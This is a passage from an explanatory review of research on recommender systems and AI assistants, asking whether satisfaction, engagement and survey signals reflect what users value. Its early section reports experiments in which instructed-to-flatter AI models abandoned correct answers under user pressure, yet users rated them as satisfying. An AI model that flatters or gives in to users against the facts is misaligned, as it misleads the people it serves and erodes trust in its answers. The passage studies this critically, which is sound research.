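People may therefore be able to distinguish emotional support from good advice if asked about each separately. In another of the experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or neutral AI. They rated the flattering one higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A single question about satisfaction would combine these judgments.

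### Accuracy and approval in different tasks

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the AI model GPT-5.4-mini. The first was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the second to be mildly flattering, and the third to be strongly flattering. The fourth had no instructions about how to behave.

The researchers first tested the versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. They then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback.

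| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version, in points out of 5 | Average gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | 0.337 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.285 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.316 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.239 |

People found the version of the model that best resisted user pressure the least satisfying to talk to. They also found it less respectful than the other three versions, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. Without user pressure, all four versions scored 53% to 54% on a test of general knowledge, so the instructions had changed how readily the model changed its answers under pressure, not its general knowledge.

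Neither flattering version scored significantly higher on satisfaction than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, even though the strongly flattering one gave in to users on nearly everything. The ordinary version already sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions, so more flattery may have had little room to raise satisfaction. A company that wanted to please its users would find no reason in these results to make the model more flattering, but some reason not to make it more accurate under pressure.

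Naveed and Fain measured accuracy, satisfaction and writing in three different tasks. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so nobody in those discussions rejected a correct answer in favor of a wrong one. People may have disliked the accuracy-first version for its tone, for disagreeing with them, or both. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, because the instructions changed tone and disagreement together.

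The emails are the closest thing in the study to a test of results, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between the versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with seven to nine in the other groups, but their emails weren't detectably better. A large difference is unlikely, since each of the other three versions probably changed the final score by no more than about 0.2 points out of 5 compared with the ordinary version. But a 0.2-point difference would still be worth mentioning, because emails improved by only about 0.3 points on average from first draft to final. The emails were also simple complaints about the wrong headphones and a noisy neighbor, so good advice may not have mattered much.

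### When approval leads to worse decisions

A preference like this can make decisions worse only if people choose the adviser they like, the adviser is wrong about something that matters, and people follow its advice. The experiments so far mostly cover one or two of these conditions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people chose the flattering AI, but no one checked whether its advice was correct. In both of Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, people followed wrong suggestions, but the more popular designs didn't reduce overall accuracy.

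The clearest evidence of harm comes from tasks where the researchers knew which answers or products were better. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 study by Bo and colleagues, *Invisible Saboteurs*, in which flattering assistance made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. In Xiao and Benbasat's shopping research, biased recommendations led people to worse products but would have scored better on a survey of confidence.

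Satisfaction can still be related to decision quality, because a helpful recommender can easily improve both. In the 2020 meal experiment, people trusted the AI more and got more answers right (74% compared with 68%) when it explained its suggestions. A survey would have correctly indicated that explanations helped. It failed only in the comparison between two kinds of explanation.

### The case for satisfaction

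Satisfaction matters in itself. Someone who enjoys choosing a film has gained something, even if a slightly better film was available. Feeling understood is also a benefit, and many people who talk to an AI about a personal problem may want comfort more than a verdict. If two shops lead people to equally good laptops, the shop that is more pleasant to use is better.

Satisfaction may also be the best evidence available in matters of taste, because no expert can say that a viewer was wrong to enjoy a film. A careful survey would ask viewers about the film instead of the website, after they have watched it and without showing them a predicted rating. If a randomized experiment compared two recommenders, a difference in these answers would be good evidence that one leads people to films they enjoy more. If one recommender drew on more of the catalogue, the experiment could also show some of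 the value of films that the other group never saw, which no single user could report.

Dissatisfaction is often more informative than satisfaction. A traveler who hates laptop D has found a real problem with it, but one who loves it doesn't know whether B would have been better. However, people may also give low scores to good advice that is demanding or unwelcome.

Even someone who cares only about satisfaction has to decide which kind to measure. In Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to no AI or to a flattering, neutral or challenging one, with which they discussed personal topics every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people with the neutral one. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70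 out of 7). The difference is small, but a survey at the end of each conversation would not have detected it.

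## Does engagement show what users value?

A company that distrusts its satisfaction surveys can look at what people do instead. Ranking by engagement treats people's behavior in a feed as revealed preferences. If people watch more videos, reply to more posts and come back more often, they presumably prefer what the service now shows them.

There is a good case that engagement shows what users value. Someone who spends an hour on an app gives up other uses of that hour, whereas answering a survey takes almost no effort. People may also say in a survey that they want documentaries because they think they should, then happily watch comedies every evening. Their choices reflect things that only they know, such as how tired they are. A company that ignored engagement would also know very little about most of its users.

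The argument assumes that people choose what they want, and that their choices indicate how much they want it. Either assumption can fail.

### An impulsive side and a reflective side

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest absentmindedly eats nearly all of them. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the guest had been eating salad, refilling the bowl would probably have been right.

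A simplified calculation shows why a platform can't tell chips from salad by measuring how long people stay. Suppose a person sees one item and continues after each item with probability q. After the first item, the person is back where they started with probability q, so the expected session length is L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q).

On one app, q is 0.9 and each item is worth 0.1 less to the person than what they would otherwise be doing. They see 10 items on average and lose 1 in total value. On another app, q is 0.5 and each item is worth 1 more than the alternative, so they see 2 items on average and gain 2 in total value. The first app gets five times the engagement, although the person would be better off never opening it.

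This calculation doesn't explain why anyone would keep watching when it leaves them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues explain it by modeling each user with an impulsive side that reacts only to the current item and a reflective side that thinks ahead. They treat the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants. They also assume the platform is trying to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading behavior and not from greed.

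Their model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective side still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next item automatically.

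A session has two phases. In the first, the person sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The reflective side has then had enough, but the person can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive side. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing and cost W each. In total:

expected session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

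The reflective side can foresee this and opens the app only if the net value is at least zero. The table shows what happens as content becomes more moreish, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measured only session length would see it triple as the value to the user fell to zero. Then the user would suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions always occur where the net value is zero. But a six-item session can also be very good for the user. If p is 0 and q is 5/6, the session is the same length and the net value is 12.

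Some moreishness can be worthwhile if it comes with better content. If an item is worth 3 + p instead of 3, the user is best off when p is about 0.29, with sessions of 2.4 items and a net value of 4.2. Sessions are longest, at 7.7 items, when p is about 0.85, but the net value is again zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the reflective side's interest for longer while giving less value per item. For example, a long series of instructional videos holds that interest for longer but gives less value per video if one short video would have been enough. Engagement can therefore mislead even when the impulsive side has no influence.

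Engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all content has similar value. If p never exceeds α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀, then maximizing engagement costs the user no more than:

2 × β × T + α × (v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

T is the session length under the feed that is best for the user. With α and β both at 0.05, a typical value of 3 and sessions of five items, the loss is at most 0.66, compared with a net value of about 10.

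Showing more options makes it more likely that at least one will appeal to the impulsive side. If each preview has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five previews and 88% with 20. More options also help the reflective side find something good. In Kleinberg and colleagues' calculations, the number of options that maximizes engagement tends to be larger than the number that is best for the user, although they also give an example of the opposite.

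The paper doesn't test this theory on real users. The model assumes that people correctly judge what a visit will be worth to them, so they never open an app that would leave them worse off on average. It can therefore explain why a feed is worse than it could be, but not why someone uses an app they would be better off without, as in the simplified calculation. Habit or poor judgment might explain that, as might a link from a friend, which can start a session before the reflective side has decided anything. The reflective side also may not always be right. Someone who planned to study but watched comedy for an hour may have needed the rest.

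### A click hides how much people gain

Engagement can mislead even if people have no impulsive side and always pick what they value most. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that displays two items at each visit. The user picks one of them or does something else. Popular items have a typical value of 1 for everyone, and doing something else has a typical value of 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and much more to a small share of users, their fans, so that the average across all users is 0. If 1% of users are fans, for example, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Each option's value also has a random part, as in the multinomial logit model.

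When a page shows two popular items, users pick one of them in 84.5% of visits. If the service replaces one with a niche item, people who aren't fans of it pick something in only 75.5% of visits. Fans pick something in nearly 100%, but each pick adds the same amount to engagement whether it is worth 1 or 99 to the user. If fans are rare enough, a service that maximizes engagement should therefore never show a niche item, so it will never find out who the fans are.

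Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts by offering one niche item and one popular item, and uses each choice to estimate how likely the user is to be a fan. If the estimate falls below its starting level, the service switches to two popular items. When fans are very rare, this test is short because people who aren't fans pick the niche item only 9% of the time, and one failure to pick it is enough for the service to switch.

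How much engagement the service loses depends on how much weight it gives to future visits. In the table, the weight is how much each visit counts compared with the one before it. The changes are relative to always showing popular items, and they apply when fans are very rare.

| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
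| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service can therefore keep both engagement and value close to their maximum without measuring value directly, though it has to give up a few picks early on.

The gain in value is so large because of the assumption that 1% of users value niche items at 99. This adds almost 1 to the average value, compared with 1.86 from a page of two popular items. Nearly all the benefit goes to that 1% of users. If they valued niche items at 10 instead, the average gain would be only about 4%.

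Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the service didn't know how values were distributed. As before, always showing popular items produced slightly more engagement but much less value, as long as strong niche tastes were rare. However, the model has only one kind of niche item. A real service might have thousands, and testing each user on all of them would take much longer. The model also leaves out boredom and changing tastes.

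Users in this model always pick the best item on the page, so their only loss is display shortfall, the loss from good items they never saw. Temptation can add a choice shortfall, the loss from picking something worse than the best item shown.

### Temptation and the alternatives

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) describe how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

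In their model, every item has two qualities: "enrichment", the value a person gets from consuming it, and "temptation", its immediate appeal. The person picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a low λ means that temptation matters more. The person also has something else to do outside the service, with its own enrichment and temptation. Here is an example with invented scores, in which λ is 0.25:

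| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Gambling on another site | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

If the service recommends only the lecture, the person goes gambling and gets nothing. If it recommends the science show, they watch it and get 6. If it adds the cat video to the page, they choose that instead and get only 2. In a model where people always choose what is best for them, an extra option can't make them worse off in this way.

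The best recommendation also depends on what else the person could do. Suppose a student should be revising for an exam, and revising has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1. Revising then scores 3.25, so even the lecture would draw the student away from it, and the service should recommend nothing.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the service should recommend the single item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round, including what the person will get if they ignore it. The proof assumes that the service knows everything except which outside option the person has at that moment. In simulations with 1,000 users, this policy beat four simpler ones in all the reported scenarios, even when the service had to use past choices and ratings to estimate what it needed to know.

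In one result that favors engagement, ranking by predicted clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the service's items were more enriching than what people would otherwise turn to, because it kept them away from those worse alternatives. So whether an engaging feed is bad for people depends partly on what they would do without it.

The test on real data is weak. It used MovieLens ratings, which the researchers assumed to reflect enrichment alone. The dataset didn't record which recommended films people had passed over, so the researchers reconstructed plausible recommendations, fitted their model and simulated choices within it. A policy designed for this model could be expected to do well in that simulation.

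Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay, while Anwar and colleagues model which item people choose. Anwar and colleagues think their model suits Netflix and YouTube better than social networks, where a person has usually consumed a post as soon as they see it.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Researchers can also ask people whether they want the posts that an engagement-based algorithm selects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study that did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023.

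A browser extension copied the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two lists together and asked, for every post, which emotions the author expressed, how the post made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also asked whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the post changed the reader's view of each side.

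The time-ordered list matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts whatever the algorithm does. This table compares the algorithm's selection with that list, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

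The algorithm's political posts were also more hostile to the reader's or the author's opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). But the algorithm's posts also made people a little happier (+0.12).

Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a time-ordered feed, which suggests they clearly preferred the algorithm. But when asked, users said they preferred its posts only slightly overall, and they liked its political posts less than those in the time-ordered feed.

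This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ, but it doesn't prove that the survey answers were right. Someone may dislike an angry post about a new law and still be glad to know about the law. Answering questions about 20 posts one by one also differs from scrolling through a feed. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). The results for anger and hostility don't depend only on readers' impressions, though, since the AI model GPT-4 gave broadly similar judgments from the text.

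### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third list. Each post scored 1 if the reader wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring posts out of roughly 20 for each person and broke ties at random.

Compared with Twitter's algorithm, the new list contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The list also contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents, so it may have reinforced views the reader already held. The two lists didn't differ significantly in how their posts made readers feel about either side.

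People may therefore sincerely want a feed that is unfair to their opponents. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In that research, ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favor their own political side more deliberately than they favor their own race or religion.

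When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. It is hard to know whether either version would work on a real platform, because the researchers had only about 20 posts per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had chosen. A platform could draw on many more, including civil posts from the other side that readers might welcome. Nobody used the new lists as a feed, so the audit can't show how they would affect engagement.

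### Changing the feed in use

The audit measured immediate reactions to single posts. Longer experiments can test whether a different feed changes how people feel about their opponents, how much they use the service and how well they are doing.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. An AI model scored political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved posts containing at least four of these kinds further down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others. The experiment lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three.

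Compared with people whose feeds were unchanged, those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys within the feed, seeing fewer of the posts lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised both by similar amounts. The effects on emotions were no longer detectable after the experiment.

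Neither change measurably affected likes, reposts or time spent. A company that tracked only engagement would have missed a difference in how angry its users felt. It could also have shown fewer hostile posts without losing much activity, although Piccardi and colleagues note that a larger study might detect a small loss.

A much longer experiment also found that companies may not have to give up engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Some rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Others added news or replaced political posts with less divisive ones.

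Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so X's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time they spent on the site.

The new rankings also slightly worsened people's reported experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization without a significant loss in user experience. People therefore do not always enjoy a less divisive feed more, and they may spend more time on a service they like less. The second point is tentative because the study measured experience across all three platforms together. The extension also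 worked only on desktop computers, so people saw their usual feeds on their phones.

Other experiments have found otherwise on politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic feed or the time-ordered one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect affective polarization (the gap in warmth toward the two parties) or self-reported well-being.

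People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people exposed to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists and kept following them, so its influence on long-time users may have largely persisted after they turned it off. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, so differences between the people could explain part of the result.

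This makes the Twitter audit harder to interpret. Milli and colleagues used the accounts people followed to represent their deliberate choices, but an algorithm may have suggested some of those accounts. The researchers acknowledge that the time-ordered list could therefore contain some of the algorithm's earlier influence.

An algorithmic feed may not always produce more engagement than a time-ordered one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model of retweeting to estimate that a time-ordered feed would lower engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but would raise it in about a third of the months.

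### Polarization and mental health

Lerman argues that the gap between engagement and value also explains larger problems, including political polarization and poor mental health among adolescents. She calls the gap "functional misalignment" because the algorithms predict behavior, as engineers designed them to. In her account, algorithms favor quick emotional reactions because these are easier to predict than considered judgments. Feedback loops then strengthen this pattern, which produces hostility, envy and distress across millions of people.

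The evidence for each step varies a lot:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement selects angrier and more hostile posts | Strong for Twitter in 2023, from comparing two feeds for the same people |
| It does so because emotional reactions are easier to predict | Plausible, but untested in these experiments |
| Hostile posts make people colder toward the other party | Causal, with an effect of about 2 degrees after a week |
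| A platform's usual algorithm increases polarization | No effect in experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram |
| Feedback loops turn small effects into large social ones | Conjecture |
| Ranking causes lasting harm to mental health | Conjecture; two experiments found no effect on well-being |

Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but the most hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. An algorithm could therefore increase hostility mainly by selecting more political posts, without learning that anger in particular is easy to trigger.

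The third and fourth steps are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to the hostile posts by 91%, probably much more than switching to a time-ordered feed would, since people with that feed still see hostile posts from accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that turning an algorithm off doesn't undo what it has already changed.

These experiments could also miss effects on society as a whole, because they changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else kept posting as before. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might make their posts less hostile to reach more readers. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a full rollout to have larger effects than their experiment, which is reasonable, but they couldn't test this with their design.

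The timing suggests that engagement ranking is not the main cause of American polarization. Stray and colleagues note that the gap between how warmly Americans feel toward their own party and toward the other party has been growing for about four decades, while most social networks adopted recommender systems only in the 2010s. These systems can't have started the trend, though they may have sped it up.

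To explain how social media could harm mental health, Lerman proposes that people naturally pay attention to those with high status, so algorithms learn to show adolescents idealized bodies and lifestyles, and repeated comparison makes them feel worse about themselves. She cites evidence that people at risk of eating disorders see more videos about extreme dieting. This doesn't establish which came first, since someone who already has an eating disorder may look for such videos, and the algorithm may respond by showing them more. Those additional videos could still make the disorder worse. Lerman acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health is disputed.

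Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Those experiments test quitting a service, so they can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of messages, lost sleep or time away from friends. The experiments that changed the ranking provide little evidence about adolescents. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only adults, as did Stray and colleagues, and the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were about 50 years old on average.

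## What can be measured or designed instead?

Engagement, ratings and satisfaction surveys can all miss a poor decision, so companies and researchers have tried other signals and designs. The table compares six of them.

| Alternative | What it measures | Evidence so far | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | What a few viewers say about one item | Small gains in live tests | Few people answer, and wording matters |
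| Quality labels and "show me less" buttons | Raters' standards and users' dislikes | Live tests, one lasting two years | Raters can be wrong, and groups can target rivals |
| Return visits | Whether a visit has a lasting effect | Simulated users only | Habit looks like value |
| Welfare models | Benefit minus cost | Simulated users only | Someone has to set the weights |
| Long-term panels | How people get on over months | A news platform, live since 2025 | Unhappy people leave |
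| User controls | What people choose for themselves | Low use on most platforms | Most people keep the default |

### Training a ranker on survey answers

Engineers at Kuaishou, the company behind the random video insertions, have also trained a ranking model on what viewers say about individual videos. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. After a viewer has watched seven seconds or half of a video, a question sometimes appears at the bottom of the screen: "Are you satisfied with this video?" The viewer can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" without interrupting the video.

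The app asks on about 0.5% of views, and viewers respond less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. In ordinary training, the far more plentiful records of clicks and viewing time would drown these answers out. The engineers avoid this by splitting the training:

1. The main part of the model learns from behavior. It compares pairs of videos and learns to give the higher score to the one that got the better response.
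2. A small add-on learns from the survey. It compares videos that people called satisfying with videos they called unsatisfying. Each part can use what the other has learned but can't change it.
3. A further training goal links the two. It pushes the main part to score satisfying videos further above unsatisfying ones, with the add-on's scores as the benchmark.
4. When the app ranks videos for viewers, it uses only the main part's scores.

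The quantity that training reduces is a weighted sum:

total error = error on behavior + λ₁ × error on survey answers + λ₂ × error on the link

The engineers choose λ₁ and λ₂, and so decide how much the survey counts. Raising λ₂ improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse.

They tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of the app:

| Measure | First part | Second part |
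|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

People reported slightly higher satisfaction and also watched more, so the company didn't have to choose between satisfaction and watch time. But it used answers to the same question both to train the model and to evaluate it, so the model may partly have learned what makes people tap "Satisfied". A week is also too short to show whether viewers were glad they spent the extra time watching.

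The people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 viewers see the question and 6,000 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 1% of the others do, the app gets 120 satisfied answers and 40 dissatisfied ones, which suggests that 75% are satisfied instead of 60%. Dividing each count by its response rate would correct this, as inverse propensity weighting does for exposure. However, the engineers don't know these rates, because they don't know how many of the viewers who didn't answer were satisfied. They can use viewing histories to estimate who tends to answer, but this won't remove the whole error if satisfaction itself makes people more likely to answer. People who give up on a video within a few seconds usually don't see the question.

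*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms, and adds public evidence. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. Since few people answer, platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers, explaining about 4% of the variation. Even a weak signal can help when a platform uses it many times. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

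The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people answer 4 or 5. YouTube once responded to this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

A random survey is harder to game than a button because a video's creator can't choose who gets the question. But a company can still pick a question because of the answers it gets. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

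### Quality labels and "show me less" buttons

A quality label is a score for an item that is the same for every user, such as the probability that a post is spam or clickbait. It may come from paid raters, a model trained on their judgments, or a fixed rule.

Two experiments suggest that such labels can reduce engagement at first and raise it later. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality labels. After a month, these users viewed about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% over three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months. These accounts come from leaked documents and books, so the details are hard to check. If they are right, a one-week test could lead a company to reject a change that its users would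 come to prefer.

Some platforms reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality. This signal can fail when a true claim is unpopular with one side.

"Show me less" buttons provide the negative feedback that clicks lack. Facebook users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Still, when the company used the negative reactions to predict dislikes, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. People can also use such feedback against others. Researchers studying Twitter in 2019 found users reporting posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Platforms respond by limiting how much one person's reports count, or by giving more weight to reports from users with a good record.

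Companies have since described some of these methods publicly. Pinterest has released a field guide to such signals, and MediaPost's *Pinterest shares ranking secrets* quotes two Pinterest employees who wrote that ranking purely by engagement can surface low-quality or even harmful content. Instagram policy staff say in Lawfare that the platform's rules keep sensationalist or misleading content out of recommendations. These accounts describe company policy rather than trial results, and the companies themselves decide what counts as sensationalist.

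### Inferring value from return visits

A service could look at when people come back, instead of asking them questions or rating posts. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a service can't tell from time on the app whether a session was good or just hard to stop. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an impulsive session has a strong effect on return visits that fades quickly, while a useful session has a weaker immediate effect that lasts longer.

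In their model, each visit adds two terms to the rate at which a person returns:

added rate after time t = α₁β₁ exp(−β₁t) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂t)

The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the useful one. Each α is the average number of extra visits that the pull triggers directly, and each β is how fast it fades. The next table uses the paper's fading rates, 4 and 1, and assumes time is in days. It compares a purely moreish visit with a purely useful one, each triggering half an extra visit on average.

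| Days since the visit | Added rate after a moreish visit | Added rate after a useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.07 |

A service can separate the two cases by the timing of the extra visits, but not by counting them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, the timing is enough to determine how moreish and how useful each kind of content is for a person. The service can then rank by usefulness alone.

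The paper tests this method only on synthetic data generated by its own model. Ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible value, while a stand-in for ranking by engagement achieved little more than half of that when usefulness and moreishness were even slightly opposed. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many, so a real service would have to pool data from similar people. The proof also assumes that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but most recommender systems learn from earlier visits.

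Habit is the bigger problem, because the method treats any lasting pull as useful. It therefore counts someone who opens an app every morning out of habit as getting value from it. In the simulation, the estimates of what was useful and what was moreish became very poor when the pull of useful content and the pull of moreish content faded at the same speed. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction.

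People may also return because their friends use the service or it sends them notifications. And some valuable services give people no reason to come back soon. A shopper who finds the right laptop may not need another for five years, while one who chose badly may return within a week to exchange it.

### Putting welfare into a formula

A service could also try to calculate directly whether a recommendation will leave someone better off. The travel study by Uğurel and Yabe does this for evenings out, using its measure of enjoyment minus travel costs. It tests two filters that can make the recommender suggest something else or nothing at all. One requires a high enough probability that the outing will be worth the trip. The other limits how much worse the suggestion may be than the best available alternative.

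Suppose the system estimates that a restaurant across town is worth 1.0 to someone and that the time they would spend travelling is worth 0.8. If its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that the trip is worthwhile is about 66%, so the restaurant passes a 60% threshold. If the system sets the value of that time 25% higher, at 1.0, the probability falls to 50% and the restaurant fails.

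Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 travelers in an invented city for 60 days and compared the policies on the last day. A traveler who followed a suggestion is "worse off" or "better off" relative to what the same traveler did in a matching simulation without recommendations.

| Policy | Average net value | Worse off | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | – | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
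| Probability filter (60%) | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The ordinary recommender harmed almost as many travelers as it helped. The regret filter reduced the share harmed by about a fifth, less than the "roughly 30%" stated in the paper's conclusion. It also closed about half the gap between the ordinary recommender and perfect knowledge. The filter worked best with a loose limit, so much of the gain may come from removing the worst suggestions. With stricter limits, travelers had to rely on their own choices more often and did worse.

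These results are less impressive than they look because the researchers used the same formula, with weights they chose, to define the filters and to score them. They tied the value of a person's time to income, so the same drive costs a high earner more than a low earner. They also assumed travel has no value in itself, so the system would steer someone who enjoys the drive toward places nearby. The ranking of the policies held in 34 of 35 checks with different settings, but these checks can't show whether real travelers would accept the formula.

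A service could let each user set the weights, or it could learn the weights from complaints about long trips. The simulated system learned them, raising its estimate of the value of a person's time by 5% after a distant outing went badly and lowering it by 3% after one went well. Its designers still decided which drawbacks to include and how quickly the system learned.

### Following the same people for months

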